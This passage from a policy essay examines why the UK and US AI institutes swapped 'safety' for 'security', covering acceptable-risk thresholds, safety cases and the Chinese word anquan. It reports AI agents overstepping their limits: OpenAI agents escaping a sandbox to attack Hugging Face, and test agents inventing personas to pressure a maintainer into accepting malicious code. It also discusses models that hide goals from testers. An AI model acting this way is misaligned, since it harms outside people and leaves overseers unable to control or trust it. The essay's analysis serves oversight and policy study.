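The break-in is harder to classify by intent. No person meant any harm, but the agents joined the attack after identifying it as outside their assigned task. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology, classed the break-in as loss of control, at level 2 on a scale up to 5. Gekker and colleagues would also count it as AI security, since their definition includes using security techniques to contain AI agents.

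Britain came closer than the US to foreseeing the attack. Kyle told Parliament in 2025 that risks might come from the models themselves, and his institute kept testing for them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on loss of control and tracks how well models can copy themselves in simplified tests. Lutnick told the US center to look for covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, but the agents in this attack were American. He did name cybersecurity, so the center had good reason to measure the hacking skills that made the attack possible. But measuring those skills won't show whether a model will use them unasked. Joe Biden's 2023 order had named escape from human control as a danger, so the US government had foreseen the problem but later left it off the center's list.

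Foresight did not help Britain much. That same month, agents in the institute's own cyber tests acted against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

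The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. It admitted that it had not anticipated behaviour this extensive and severe in its own tests, even though it had spent years studying loss of control in other people's models. This suggests that a good remit is only a small part of being prepared.

The remits also gave neither institute access to OpenAI's internal tests. Covino and colleagues note that no federal rule requires American companies to report on models they use internally or on incidents involving those models. They think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws too. Even if loss of control had been on the US center's list, the center would still have depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened.

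### Safety without thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers had damaged the word "safety" before any government dropped it. In established fields, they argue, somebody first decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that level. AI developers adopted the vocabulary without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

The medical chatbot illustrates the missing step. Suppose, for illustration, that a health service decides the chatbot may miss at most one heart attack in 1,000. A tester then gives it 3,000 realistic cases and it misses none. If its true failure rate were one in 1,000, the chance of missing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the tester can be fairly confident that it meets the limit. Engineers already grade protective systems in a similar way. At one common level, a system may fail between once in 100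 and once in 1,000 times when it is needed, and at the strictest, between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000.

The tester can't say whether one in 1,000 is the right limit, because that depends on what risks people are willing to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West take this from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should estimate risks and the public, through its institutions, should decide which to accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in everyday life. He worked on the question of acceptable risk during the arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West don't accept competition with China as an excuse for skipping it.

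Khlaaf and Myers West give the "safety case" as an example of what they call "safety revisionism". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI companies and researchers have used the term for claims such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how small the chance must be. They also tend to test models in general, whereas an aviation authority certifies a particular aircraft design rather than "vehicles" as a whole. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about armed forces, whose officials may hear familiar terms and assume that the usual checks have been done.

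One could see the new names as a partial correction. If tests of capabilities are not really safety tests, a body that mostly runs such tests is more accurately named without the word "safety". The US center found that GPT-5 scored 87 per cent on graduate-level science, but that score is little evidence of whether the model would advise the right people to go to hospital.

But Lutnick and Kyle set no thresholds for "security" either. Lutnick promised that AI systems would meet "our national security standards" but gave no figures, and Kyle did not say how much help with a pathogen would be too much. Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards makes security worse, because the two interact. For example, a commercial model inside a military system gives attackers new ways in, and a system they have tampered with may pick the wrong targets. Khlaaf and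 Myers West name the British institute as one of the bodies taking this approach.

They also found it ironic that JD Vance, after dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" in his Paris speech, said that the future of AI would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", whose reliability depends in large part on safety engineering.

On balance, dropping "safety" from the names probably made the fault slightly worse. An MP could reasonably have asked an AI Safety Institute how safe is safe enough, and having no answer would have embarrassed the institute. Under the new names, no one is clearly responsible for answering that question.

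Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is weaker for the rarest and worst hazards. Nobody knows how often a chatbot's help would lead to an epidemic, so a limit like Starr's would be hard to check. Khlaaf and Myers West also treated worries about autonomous AI as speculative, about a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The escaped agent is also harder to test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The medical chatbot probably makes its mistakes whether or not anyone is watching, so 3,000 clean trials are informative, but the same number might show very little about an agent that recognises tests. Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine models' internal workings as well, though they admit that the methods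 are not yet mature enough to establish whether a model has a hidden goal.

Still, older safety habits could have helped OpenAI. IST reports that OpenAI said earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up. An airline would treat that as a near miss and investigate it before the next flight.

### One word in Chinese

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so a literal translation of the British institute's name would be the same before and after its February 2025 renaming. Xingyu Zhao, who works on cybersecurity at Wuhan University, opens his paper with the renaming for this reason.

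Zhao is mainly worried about engineering. Suppose a company claims to have addressed every hazard it identified in its self-driving car, but an attacker could bypass the checks on software updates and change how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call this an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may recheck their list of possible accidents and never ask who could tamper with an update. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word for guarding people and property, for security. Laws and technical standards would keep their official names, because many already use *anquan* for cybersecurity and data security.

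Zhao concedes that established usage is the strongest objection to the proposal. In Zhao's account, Chinese researchers know the difference between the two ideas but have to explain it again each time.

English speakers merge the ideas of safety and security even though they have a word for each. In 2023 the British government used "safety" to cover both terrorism and accidents. Since 2025 it has used "security" to cover both attacks and harm that models cause with no attacker involved. Explaining to Chi Onwurah why the institute should test models from every country, Kyle (2025) wrote, "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it comes from." The sentence also describes how ministers now use the word, which is similar to how Chinese speakers use *anquan*.

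This has been useful because it kept loss of control in the British remit when "safety" was out of favour. The drawback is the reverse of the one Zhao describes. The word "security" leads people to look for an attacker, but in OpenAI's case there was none until the company's own agents became one.

### Three readings

People have drawn three main conclusions from the renamings. Some think the governments narrowed the protection they offer the public, some think they described existing work more clearly, and others think they changed a word so that the work could survive.

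If protection narrowed, officials should have stopped examining some hazard they used to examine. The benefits tool is the obvious candidate. But the British institute had published little on bias before 2025, so the public mainly lost a commitment to future work. Birtwistle's complaint to LBC was accordingly about risks that the government had "previously committed to tackling". The loss still matters, because an institute with early access to frontier models could have developed tests that nobody else could. In the United States, the claim that protection narrowed fits NIST as a whole, which dropped fairness from its consortium's terms, better than it fits the center.

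Kyle and Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, favoured the second reading. If they were right, the new name should describe the institute's work better than the old one, and for a while it did. Most of the institute's early published tests concerned weapons, hacking and safeguards, and "security" suits the case of the novice and the pathogen well. By late 2026 the work had expanded to include alignment, emotional dependence on chatbots and agents that misbehave without being instructed to, and the old name would have described this broader work better.

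The American name marked a clearer change than the British one. NIST's March 2026 presentation lists the center's other focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, shaping international conditions to favour American AI, tracking competition with China and supporting secure deployment. Elizabeth Kelly's plans for 2024 contained little like the first three. This supports Carvão's view that the renaming marked a change of priorities, though much of the center's testing would still have fitted under the old name.

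Hardly anyone publicly argues for the third reading, that the renaming was political cover. This isn't strong evidence against it, because political cover stops working once the people using it admit to it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation came closest to making the argument in June 2025. MacKenzie reported that he credited the survival of the center's core mission to bipartisan, industry and public support.

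The center's guidance on rogue agents is the best test of this idea. The guidance is what we would expect if the staff had continued unfashionable work under an acceptable name, but after the break-ins of 2026 a center with any name would have had to respond. The center had also survived the dismissals of early 2025 under its old name. There is even less for the idea to explain in Britain, where ministers were already funding the institute generously, though the new name may have made the institute easier to defend in Washington.

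Political cover also has a drawback, because the center will find it hard to ask Congress for money to study loss of control while its published tasks don't mention the subject.

The three readings are compatible, and which one people choose seems to depend a good deal on the hazard that worries them. People who had hoped the government would test benefits tools have lost something, while those who care about pathogens have lost very little and may prefer the new label. Of the three, the second reading best explains Britain's renaming in February 2025, if one accepts that the remit shrank. It is the weakest explanation of the US renaming, because Lutnick added so much that the old institute had never done.

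### Separate causes

Seth and Sankarapu list the British and American renamings alongside the titles of the international summits, which went from "Safety" at Bletchley Park in 2023 to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in Delhi in 2026. They caution that each shift "has an independent cause", but they think all of the shifts move away from checking for catastrophic risks before release as the main public theme.

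The history of the names mostly supports this caution, because the changes had different motives. Kyle wanted a focus on crime and national security, Lutnick wanted standards, and Donald Trump disliked the word "artificial". These causes were not completely separate, since British ministers had reasons to pay attention to US policy, and the international network changed its name only after two of its leading members had changed theirs, but nobody has produced evidence of a common plan.

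Seth and Sankarapu are also right about the direction of the public language, at least until Andy Burnham's warning in November 2026. But the work did not always change in the same direction. The British institute did more on catastrophic risks after its renaming than before.

Another possible explanation for the common direction doesn't depend on names. Companies want to release models quickly, governments want their own industries to win, and researchers prefer measurements they can make. All three pressures favour testing how a model behaves over the slower work of finding out why it behaves that way. This would help explain why the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which kept "safety" in their names, also spend much of their time testing models from the outside.
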